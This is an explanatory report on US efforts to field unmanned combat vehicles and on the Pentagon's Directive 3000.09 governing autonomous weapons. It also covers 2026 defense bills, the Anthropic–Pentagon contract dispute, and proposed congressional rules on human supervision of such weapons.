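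The count of zero depends on leaving out bomb-disposal robots. Ground robots had responded to more than 11,000 incidents involving improvised bombs by October 2006, according to the Department of Defense, and about 8,000 ground robots of all kinds had served in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2010. If the Army had still owned 5,200 of them in 2015 and had counted each one as a combat vehicle, they would have made up exactly a third of a fleet with 10,400 crewed vehicles.

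There is a case for counting them. They met the department's own definition of an unmanned vehicle, which covers any powered vehicle that carries no human operator, armed or not, and they worked in combat zones. They also did what Senator Warner most wanted, since a soldier does not have to approach a bomb if a robot does it instead.

"Ground combat vehicle" usually means something that fights or carries troops into a fight, and a 50-pound robot with a camera and a gripper does neither. It travels to the job in the back of a crewed truck, and it replaces a bomb technician in a padded suit, leaving the number of tanks unchanged. The enacted goal also excludes nearly all of these robots, because the services bought them outside Future Combat Systems. Anyone who counted them toward the goal would also have to count the Army's trucks, wheeled generators and similar equipment, which would make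 the fraction meaningless.

### Why the Army got nowhere near it

Poor off-road navigation explains why the Army had no autonomous tanks, but only partly explains why it had no unmanned ones. Machines could not reliably drive themselves across country at the time of the 2004 race, and mud, tall grass and hidden ditches still gave them trouble in 2015. But Congress had asked for remotely controlled vehicles, and a person can steer around a ditch.

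Remote control requires a reliable radio link and enough soldiers to operate the vehicle. The link must carry live video, and hills, buildings and jammers can all interrupt it. An Abrams tank has a crew of four. If a remotely controlled version needs a driver, a gunner and a commander at consoles, the Army moves three soldiers to a safer place but reduces the crew by only one. In trials in Colorado in 2020, the Army used two soldiers to run each robotic vehicle. In 2011, the Department of Defense gave both problems as reasons for wanting more autonomy, which it hoped would reduce "the manpower burden" and the dependence on fast communications links that had to work full time. Autonomous navigation helps with both, because a vehicle that can drive itself needs less video and fewer drivers.

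These difficulties made unmanned vehicles less attractive, but they don't explain why the Army bought none. The wars probably explain more. After 2006 the Pentagon spent over $40 billion on more than 20,000 mine-resistant trucks, heavy crewed vehicles with hulls shaped to deflect a blast. Warner had expected fear of casualties to lead the military to take soldiers out of vehicles. When casualties came, commanders needed something within months, and the fastest remedy was to put soldiers in stronger vehicles and send small robots ahead to look for bombs.

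Congress had also made the goal depend on a single program, and the Army had first say over what to cut from it. The robots were immature in 2007, which was a fair reason to cut them first, and better machines would surely have had more support. But many of the crewed vehicles' technologies were immature too, and the Army kept those. Cost and Army priorities seem to have decided the matter, and the technical problems made the decision easier.

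### The Robotic Combat Vehicle and Ukraine

A few years after the 2015 deadline, the Army tried again with its Robotic Combat Vehicle program, this time without a target for the share of vehicles that would be unmanned. The program began with three sizes, from a light scout of under 10 tons to a heavy version that could fight beside tanks. In 2023 the Army reduced these to one common vehicle and hired four companies to build prototypes. It chose Textron's design early in 2025 and hoped to equip the first unit in 2028.

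A few weeks later the Army stopped the program, as part of a wider reorganization that also cut a new light tank. Army leaders said they still wanted ground robots, but did not want to pay around $3 million each for robots that a drone costing less than $1,000 could destroy. In 2000, officials expected that removing the crew would make a vehicle lighter and easier to send to war, and by 2025 the vehicle also had to be cheap enough for the Army to accept losing it.

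The cheap drones in that comparison came from Ukraine, where ground robots have spread in a form that Congress did not envision in 2000. Ukrainian units use thousands of small tracked and wheeled robots, many of them made in workshops. Most carry ammunition and food forward and bring wounded soldiers back, along roads where drones attack anything that moves. Others lay mines or carry a machine gun. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, and in July 2025 another brigade reported taking prisoners in the same way. The defense ministry planned to supply 15,000 ground robots in 2025.

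Soldiers steer most of these machines by remote control, and jamming and mud stop many of them, so the two problems the Pentagon complained of in 2011 remain. Ukraine accepts these problems because it is short of infantry and each robot is cheap. Its experience suggests that large numbers of remotely controlled ground vehicles were feasible long before full autonomy, if an army was willing to buy simple ones and lose them. It is much weaker evidence about unmanned tanks, which Ukraine doesn't have either.

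### What Congress asks for now

Both sides in that war have set up separate organizations for unmanned systems, Ukraine in June 2024 and Russia in November 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes how this influenced the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. In June 2026 the committee proposed a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, and this one would oversee the integration of drones into operations, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. A four-star officer would lead it and have limited power to buy equipment directly from the market. Committee staff described the debate as "very long, very spirited and very useful". Members had also considered creating a new military service.

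The proposal would permit the Pentagon to create the command without requiring it to, so in one respect it is weaker than section 220, which set a goal. But it addresses a weakness that contributed to the earlier effort's failure. When the Army was choosing what to cut in 2007, nobody with rank and a budget was responsible for arguing to keep the robots. The House bill had no matching language, and Federal Budget IQ expected the negotiators to settle the question.

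The negotiators' text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, 2026. It was still a bill when Carter (2026) described it that evening in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* Two of its provisions come closest to the 2015 goal.

Section 241 calls for a plan and report on "drone-centric reconnaissance and security formations and autonomous capabilities". An earlier version, section 253 of the House committee's June bill, appears in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a copy on a bill-tracking site. That version would require the Army to plan one or more experimental battalion-sized units, usually several hundred soldiers each, that use unmanned aircraft to scout and strike. At least one would belong to a division. The Army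 would have to compare this type of unit with ordinary cavalry and scout units on effectiveness, survivability, targeting and cost, and send Congress the plan and a funding estimate within 180 days.

That version covered aircraft, not ground vehicles. It is also much more cautious than section 220. In 2000 Congress chose a fraction first and asked the services to work out how to reach it, while the Army's weapons buyer warned that soldiers would take years to learn how to fight with the machines. Under the 2026 proposal, the Army would find out whether such a unit works well before anyone decides how many to have. McNabb (2026), in *House FY27 NDAA Signals Drones Have Become Core Military Infrastructure*, sees the same change across the House bill, with the focus moving from what the military should buy to how it should train, organize and supply units that use drones every day.

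Section 226 sets "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels, the Navy's drone boats and ships. A May draft of the provision, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, gave the Navy 180 days to take the steps needed to make current and planned vessels able to operate autonomously when communications fail or satellite navigation is unavailable. The Navy would then have to brief Congress on whether the vessels could carry out "preauthorized mission tasks without continuous human control", stay within set safety limits, and change or abandon a mission under preset rules.

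In 2000 Congress wanted vehicles without people on board but accepted that someone would control them the whole time. In this provision, House lawmakers assumed that the control link would break and asked for a vessel that could carry on without it. The human role would shift toward authorizing the mission in advance, and the operator would watch and intervene when the link allowed. The same draft would have barred the Navy from accepting any unmanned surface vessel until its leaders had worked out how to use such vessels in at least one combat role. Williams (2026), in *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster*, described the effort as a push for a clear strategy.

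Congress no longer seems to set targets for how much of a fleet should be unmanned. The section headings in the December bill's procurement and research titles include no such target. Congress still sets fleet sizes, usually as a minimum for a specific aircraft that it does not want a service to retire. The December bill limits cuts to the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, and the House draft in May would have kept the Air Force's fleet of C-130 transport planes at 271.

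Congress also sometimes requires a particular machine to be unmanned. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* quotes the compromise defense bill for fiscal year 2026, which would bar the Navy from signing a construction contract for the first version of its Modular Attack Surface Craft until it certified that the vessels would be "purpose-built unmanned vessels" with no provision for a crew. This requirement is narrower than the goal of making a third of the fleet unmanned, but it would be binding.

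## How the US directive on autonomous weapons works

Someone can still control a ship that has no crew aboard, so a rule requiring a vessel to be unmanned does not determine who supervises its weapons. Directive 3000.09 governs that supervision for the US military. Its latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023.

The NSPM-11 memorandum, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, set a September 3 deadline for updating the directive. No published update was known by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use. The department released the 2012 and 2023 versions to the public and would probably publish a new one too, but the memorandum does not require it to.

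The order leaves the content fairly open, and the Pentagon could satisfy it with a light edit or a new policy. The new version has to account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and agree with the rest of the memorandum. The memorandum requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could be read to include the directive's review process, but they must also test AI rigorously and keep it controllable, and commanders stay accountable for its use. The memorandum does not mention human judgment, the central idea of the existing directive.

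A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgment. The new version did not yet exist, so his letter is not evidence of what the department has written since.

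### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems throughout the Department of Defense, from design and testing to purchase and use. It includes non-lethal weapons, so a device that jams enemy radar can count. It also covers weapons carried by crewed aircraft, such as a missile that picks its own target.

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, including unarmed military rescue robots. It does not require a soldier to monitor a robot that searches a bombed barracks by itself, or to be able to stop it, although other safety rules may require this and the Army may have good reasons to do it anyway.

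The directive also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire or laser. A mine attacks whatever sets it off without any operator, but the United States has separate policies for mines. The directive excludes cyber weapons because several other policies already governed them, according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that led the 2023 revision (DefenseScoop, 2023).

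The directive binds only the Department of Defense. In a 2023 review produced with a Harvard Law School clinic, the campaign group Human Rights Watch pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively. It also does not cover police forces or border agencies.

The directive applies less clearly to software that chooses targets but fires nothing. For example, a program might merge satellite images and radio intercepts into a list of 50 buildings to strike, which aircrews then bomb with ordinary guided bombs. The bombs are semi-autonomous at most, and the program may not be a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right. Some members of Congress seem to see the same gap, because a House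 bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The directive's 2023 text has several specific testing protocols for AI inside a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as having none for AI, which is fair for planning software but wrong for weapons.

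### Judgment, testing and controls

The main requirement is that designers build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this includes commanders, the judgment can take place during planning, hours before launch. A separate rule on conduct requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when troops may fire.

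Much of the rest of the directive is about testing. Engineers must check that the hardware and software work as designed, and the military services must then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A seeker that finds tanks on a test range may fail once the other side welds cages onto them or puts out inflatable decoys. Testers must also look for unintended or unexpected behavior and ways to hack the system, and confirm that programmers can quickly retrain its software on new data.

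Testing continues after the weapon enters service. For example, an update might add a state for returning fire to an armed vehicle whose software already has states for driving, tracking and firing. Testers must identify the new state, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order them to study how the vehicle behaves in it. The director may also require retesting of the whole vehicle, because the update changes how it moves from one state to another. The service that owns the vehicle must also monitor whether conditions in the field have drifted from those in the tests.

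The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures. Under its definition of "failure", minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The Pentagon treats weapons in general this way, and a rule that tolerated no errors would ban artillery. But the directive lets whoever approves the weapon decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

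No weapon containing a frontier AI model, meaning a leading general-purpose model, is publicly known to have undergone these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using such a model in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to allow the company's models to be used this way, saying frontier models were not yet reliable enough.

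Besides an understandable display, the directive requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and the services must certify that operators have been trained on the system. The procedure for switching off a function need not work in the middle of an attack. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person end an engagement under way. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, go somewhat further and call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The text does not explain how a munition with no radio link after launch could comply, though a self-destruct timer might be enough.

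### When communications fail

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained a rule on lost communications that the department dropped in 2023. Under that rule, if an operator had marked two trucks as targets for an armed drone and a jammer then cut the link, the drone could still attack those trucks but could not search for a third.

The rule was one of the conditions for skipping senior review. A weapon that did not meet those conditions could still go ahead if senior officials approved it. In 2012, a drone that found its own targets when jammed would have needed their approval, as it would today.

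The department dropped a specific instruction to designers, who now have to work out from more general provisions what a weapon should do without a communications link. One provision requires a weapon that cannot keep to its intended limits to break off or get further input, and without a link it can only break off. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. A careful engineer would probably derive the old rule from these provisions. But jamming is also a major reason to want a drone that can choose targets alone, so it is strange that the directive became less explicit on this point.

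### The senior review

Every US weapon goes through some testing and legal review. Unless it qualifies for an exemption, an autonomous weapon also needs unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
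| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that people can exercise it with this weapon |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within intended limits | No separate check |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that programmers can correct it quickly |
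| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the display is understandable |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

Formal development starts fairly late. For a major program it begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and for others after a preliminary design review. A laboratory can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype without approval from anyone on this list. It does need approval before the prototype is used in war, because "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use.

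An approved weapon needs a new review if it goes substantially outside what the officials approved because of changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures it will face. This rule is easy enough to apply to a missile that gets new software every few years, but harder to apply to a drone that gets new software every two weeks. Each update may be too small to require a review, but 20 of them together might change the drone substantially.

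Four kinds of weapon can skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed vehicle or a base with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again targeting only equipment;
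- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

These exemptions cover the senior review alone. The rules on judgment, testing, displays and legality still apply.

The directive does not name an official to decide whether a weapon is exempt. Under the department's purchasing rules, someone has to document the decision before development and again before fielding. A service can ask a working group of lawyers, testers and policy staff for advice on whether its weapon needs review. In practice the services probably classify their own weapons, at least initially. Human Rights Watch asked the department to clarify who is responsible.

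The list of those who must submit weapons for review may also need revising. It includes the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to start operating by October 1, 2027. If this command buys its own drones, the 2023 text does not explicitly require it to submit them for review. The general requirement that autonomous weapons get approval would still apply, and the updated directive could add an explicit requirement for the command to submit its weapons.

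### Waivers and the public record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but only at the request of the vice chairman or one of three under secretaries (policy, research and engineering, or acquisition and sustainment). The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts.

A waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not cover the separate sections on human judgment and testing, so a service that gets a waiver must still test the weapon, although no senior official will have checked that it did. The 2012 version of the directive expressly barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but it separately requires every service to conduct legal reviews of these weapons. A waiver does not cover that requirement either, so the change probably matters little.

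In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States may not have been building weapons that needed it. Designers may also have stayed within the exemptions to avoid the review, in which case the requirement affected designs even though no review took place.

Since then, the department has stopped answering the question. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not discuss the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Secrecy about a weapon's targets or weak points is easy to defend, but the number of reviews held each year would seem to tell an enemy little. Without even that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the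 three officials ever refuse approval.

### Three weapons on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or the weapon is only for semi-autonomous use. The next questions deal with the defensive exemptions and the one for non-lethal force. If every answer is "no", the weapon goes to the senior officials.

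**An armed vehicle whose operator picks each target is a semi-autonomous weapon.** For example, a tracked robot with a machine gun drives itself along a street, spots three armed men behind a wall and shows them to a soldier two kilometers away. The soldier selects one, and the robot aims and fires. This robot leaves the flowchart at the first question and needs no senior review, even though the targets are people and the robot does nearly everything except choose which one to shoot.

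Whether the robot needs the review depends on how the Army intends to use it and what modes it has. If the software has a mode for firing at anyone in the street without an operator selecting the target, the robot needs the review, even if the unit expects to leave that mode off. If the robot would need small changes to do this, the requirement is less certain. According to Just Security, some weapons able to operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. To address this, the directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption unless they have approval. This safeguard depends on commanders obeying the rule.

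The Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided ship's gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor monitors it. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon. But it defends a crewed ship, it targets missiles, and the sailor can stop it, so the answer to the second question is "yes" and it does not need the review.

The exemption exists because missiles can arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. If ten missiles arrive over 20 seconds, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have two seconds per missile, and the crew would be safer if the sailor only watched for mistakes. The gun is also unlikely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a missile in the open sea. Each condition in the exemption reduces the danger. The exemption would not cover using the same automatic mode against buildings on shore.

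If the Navy puts the gun on a drone ship, there is no crew to protect, so the gun fails the second question. It passes the next one, which covers the defense of unmanned vessels. The operator is now at a console on land or on another ship, and the gun is operator-supervised only while the operator has a working link to it.

**A munition that finds its own targets.** An artillery unit launches a small winged munition into an area of 100 square kilometers, programmed to destroy a certain model of tank. It circles for an hour, recognizes a tank of that model and dives into it. No operator selected that tank, and a model of tank does not count as a target group. The munition also isn't defending anything, and it explodes. The answer to every question is therefore "no", and the munition needs both approvals.

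A similar munition can avoid the review if the unit fires it differently. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch, if the unit's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose. Suppose the seeker can detect targets within one kilometer, and the operator fires at a column of tanks moving at 30 kilometers an hour. After a two-minute flight, the tanks have moved at most one kilometer, so they are still within range of the seeker. After 30 minutes, they could be 15 kilometers away in any direction. The munition would have to search an area 225 times as large, where it might well find someone else's tanks or a tractor that looks like a tank. The directive makes the classification depend on probability, but it sets no probability threshold and no limit on flight time.

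### What "appropriate levels" does not require

If the three officials are satisfied with the munition that circles for an hour, the directive's main phrase does not require anyone to approve the particular tank it attacks, watch its video or keep a radio link to it. The commander exercises human judgment by deciding to launch it into that area, at that time, with that list of targets, based on what the commander knows about who else is there. US officials have similarly described the standard as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023).

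Human Rights Watch objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides. Three years later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained to Congress that the phrase is undefined.

At the January 2023 briefing, an official said the revision had removed several uses of the word "control" because it had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. The official said it was "cleaner" to concentrate on the continuing requirement for human judgment. To explain what level of human judgment is "appropriate", the department relies on its older argument that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

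The argument holds against a single fixed level. Any level that suited the circling munition, such as approval of each target, would make the ship's gun useless against ten missiles, and a level low enough for the gun would be reckless for a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town. But a definition could set different levels for different cases, as the department already does in the exemptions, which distinguish people from equipment and defense from attack.

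The review makes the phrase somewhat more specific, since officials have to check the weapon's limits on time and area and its risk to bystanders. But those limits only have to be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If a commander intends a munition to roam over 700 square kilometers for six hours, it complies by staying within those limits. The three officials judge whether that much freedom is appropriate, and they do not publish their reasons. If they did, their decisions would gradually define the phrase, as court rulings define "reasonable care". For now, neither the department's critics nor its defenders can point to a weapon that fails the standard or one that it has stopped.

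Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Congress may instead keep the Pentagon's wording. A Senate committee's draft would write that wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment," into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

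### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz called the 2023 text "not a major policy change". Both versions have the same main requirement and the same system of two approvals, but several details differ.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform may not select new targets | No explicit rule; a weapon with an autonomous mode needs senior review |
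| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Those on crewed platforms or at crewed bases; they may not select humans as targets | Also those that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, or that protect a base from a distance; they may target only equipment |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other conditions |
| Modified weapons | No detailed rule | New review if the changes are substantial |
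| Artificial intelligence | Not mentioned | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles and pass specific tests |
| Military officer who approves | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Does not mention the legal review, which a separate rule requires |

Klare (2023), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to deploy by clarifying how the review works. This view has some merit, since a program manager in 2012 had a few paragraphs to go on, while a manager in 2023 had a flowchart, a longer list of criteria and a working group to consult. Breaking Defense likewise presented these as a clearer path to approval. But a clear procedure also makes it harder to claim afterward that nobody knew a weapon needed review. The revision adds checks on area, bystanders and software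 changes, which constrain programs at least on paper. Its broader exemption for defending drone ships and vehicles loosens the rules, and is the change most likely to matter as the services buy more of them.

Human Rights Watch probably worried too much about some of the smaller edits. The department replaced "shall" with "will" throughout, which the group read as turning obligations into predictions. An official replied that the change was unintentional, and the Pentagon's style guide does tell drafters not to use "shall". The group had a stronger case about testing. In 2012 the purpose of testing was to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, and in 2023 it was to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. It is also easier to satisfy, since someone has to decide how much confidence is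 sufficient.

Human Rights Watch also criticized the new definition of an "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. The group feared that the department would no longer count harm that spreads from a legitimate target, as when a strike damages a power line and a hospital loses electricity. An official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which the group did not quote, so the hospital's loss of power would still count if the damage went beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allowed.

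## How Congress has tried to put human supervision into law

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress, which it could not do with a statute. This mattered little while the Pentagon left the text mostly alone, but it became important in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that included the line "speed wins" and treated slowness as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In June, the White House ordered an update to the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, suggested that Congress consider turning all or part of the directive into law. Congress and the Pentagon were already on poor terms, and Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes a year of public disagreements between them.

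Members of Congress who liked the 2023 wording now had a reason to write it into law before someone replaced it, and those who found it too weak had a chance to add to it. Until then, Congress had mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed.

### Three duties to report

Congress added one reporting duty a year. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons. The briefing can come after the new text is in force. For example, if the Pentagon met its September 3 deadline for the 2026 update, it had until October 3 to brief the committees.

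The act for fiscal year 2025 added a requirement for annual reports, through the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys under the directive, including any that received a waiver of the senior review. The committees should therefore learn details that the department declines to make public, such as whether any weapon has ever passed the review.

Section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days. President Trump signed the act on December 18, 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The notice must be unclassified, which should make it easier for members of Congress to discuss a waiver openly, though the department can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

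Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in section 1061. Suppose the deputy secretary waives the review of a new drone on March 1 and expects the waiver to last six months. The department must notify the committees by March 31. If the waiver then runs for three years, the department does not have to notify them again, and later annual reports might not list a waiver from an earlier year. They propose an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected period, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

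Two broader sections of the same act are also relevant to supervision. Section 1535 requires a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making, and to report by January 31, 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. As of the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April 1 deadline. Section 1533 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so software for a weapon that 40 soldiers operate would not have to be assessed.

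These provisions give Congress a chance to object to a weapon, but none of them stops the Pentagon from fielding it. That chance is useful only if members read the reports and are willing to act on them.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

Two months after section 1061 became law, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was trying to hold the Pentagon to stricter limits than any Congress had set. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million, but it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to include the term "any lawful use" in AI contracts, and the department gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept that term.

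Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He did not ask for a permanent ban, and he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense and that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

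The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". He said it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

The two sides stated similar intentions but disagreed about who should be able to enforce the limit. The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters can hold a government, but not a software supplier, responsible for military decisions, and that commanders need to know their tools will work. Parnell, though, was describing an intention, which the department can change. The word "lawful" added little protection, because no statute prohibited weapons that choose their own targets, and the directive allows them if they pass review.

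The talks failed. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which was meant to also keep it out of military contractors' work. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

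OpenAI meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so the clause may prohibit very little.

A contract is a poor way to impose such a rule because it covers only one company's product, and only for as long as the contract lasts. A department that dislikes the terms can also buy from a competitor. By summer, several members of Congress were drafting limits that would apply regardless of who supplied the software.

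### What the 2026 bills would require of operators

Democrats introduced the bills, mostly in June. The bills use similar wording but differ on whether an operator must watch the weapon, stop it, or take responsibility for it.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the strictest monitoring requirement. Their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would require personnel to "consistently monitor any deployed artificial intelligence-enabled autonomous weapons systems", which the directive does not. The bill also includes an unusual exception. The secretary of defense could field a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable for the job than supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days.

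Under that exception, a machine can operate without supervision if evidence shows that it performs better that way. A court might not uphold an objection from one of the committees, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a law.

The Coons-Reed bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by setting two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels describe danger, and the bill does not specify what a person must do at either one. The bill is looser than the directive in one respect, because a single under secretary would verify each weapon, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, while the directive requires three officials to agree. But each verification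 would expire after three years.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, also in the U.S. Senate, has the fullest description of what an operator should be able to do, but also the most loopholes. A commander or operator must be able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force". Because the list uses "or", someone able to watch a weapon but not stop it might satisfy the text. The duties to allow supervision and intervention during a mission apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a munition with no radio link could therefore argue that supervision is inappropriate given the design, even though the company chose that design.

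Kelly's bill is stricter about testing. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. During testing, a team would try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon. The bill would also give operators a way to report doubts about a weapon "without fear of reprisal" and require them to keep practicing identifying targets manually.

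Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate, has the plainest language on stopping a weapon. It would require that operators of supervised weapons be able to "intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is close to the directive's definition of such a weapon. Coons and Reed ask for "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. Their wording sets no time limit, so a deactivation command that arrives after the strike might comply.

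Jamming makes all these promises harder to keep. Kelly would require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when a weapon is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". This is feasible for a gun on a crewed ship, because a sailor can walk over to it, but it is close to a contradiction for a drone, because the jammer blocks the link that manual control needs. Senator Adam Schiff took a more practical approach in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), known as the HALO Act. It would restore the rule on lost communications that the Pentagon dropped in 2023 and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms.

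The HALO Act would also make one person, a "designated commander", accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. This commander would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". Schiff defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be an admiral or general a thousand miles away who could not control a platoon's drone. The bill is stricter than the others on existing weapons. After a review, the Pentagon would have to stop using any system that it could not attest was compliant.

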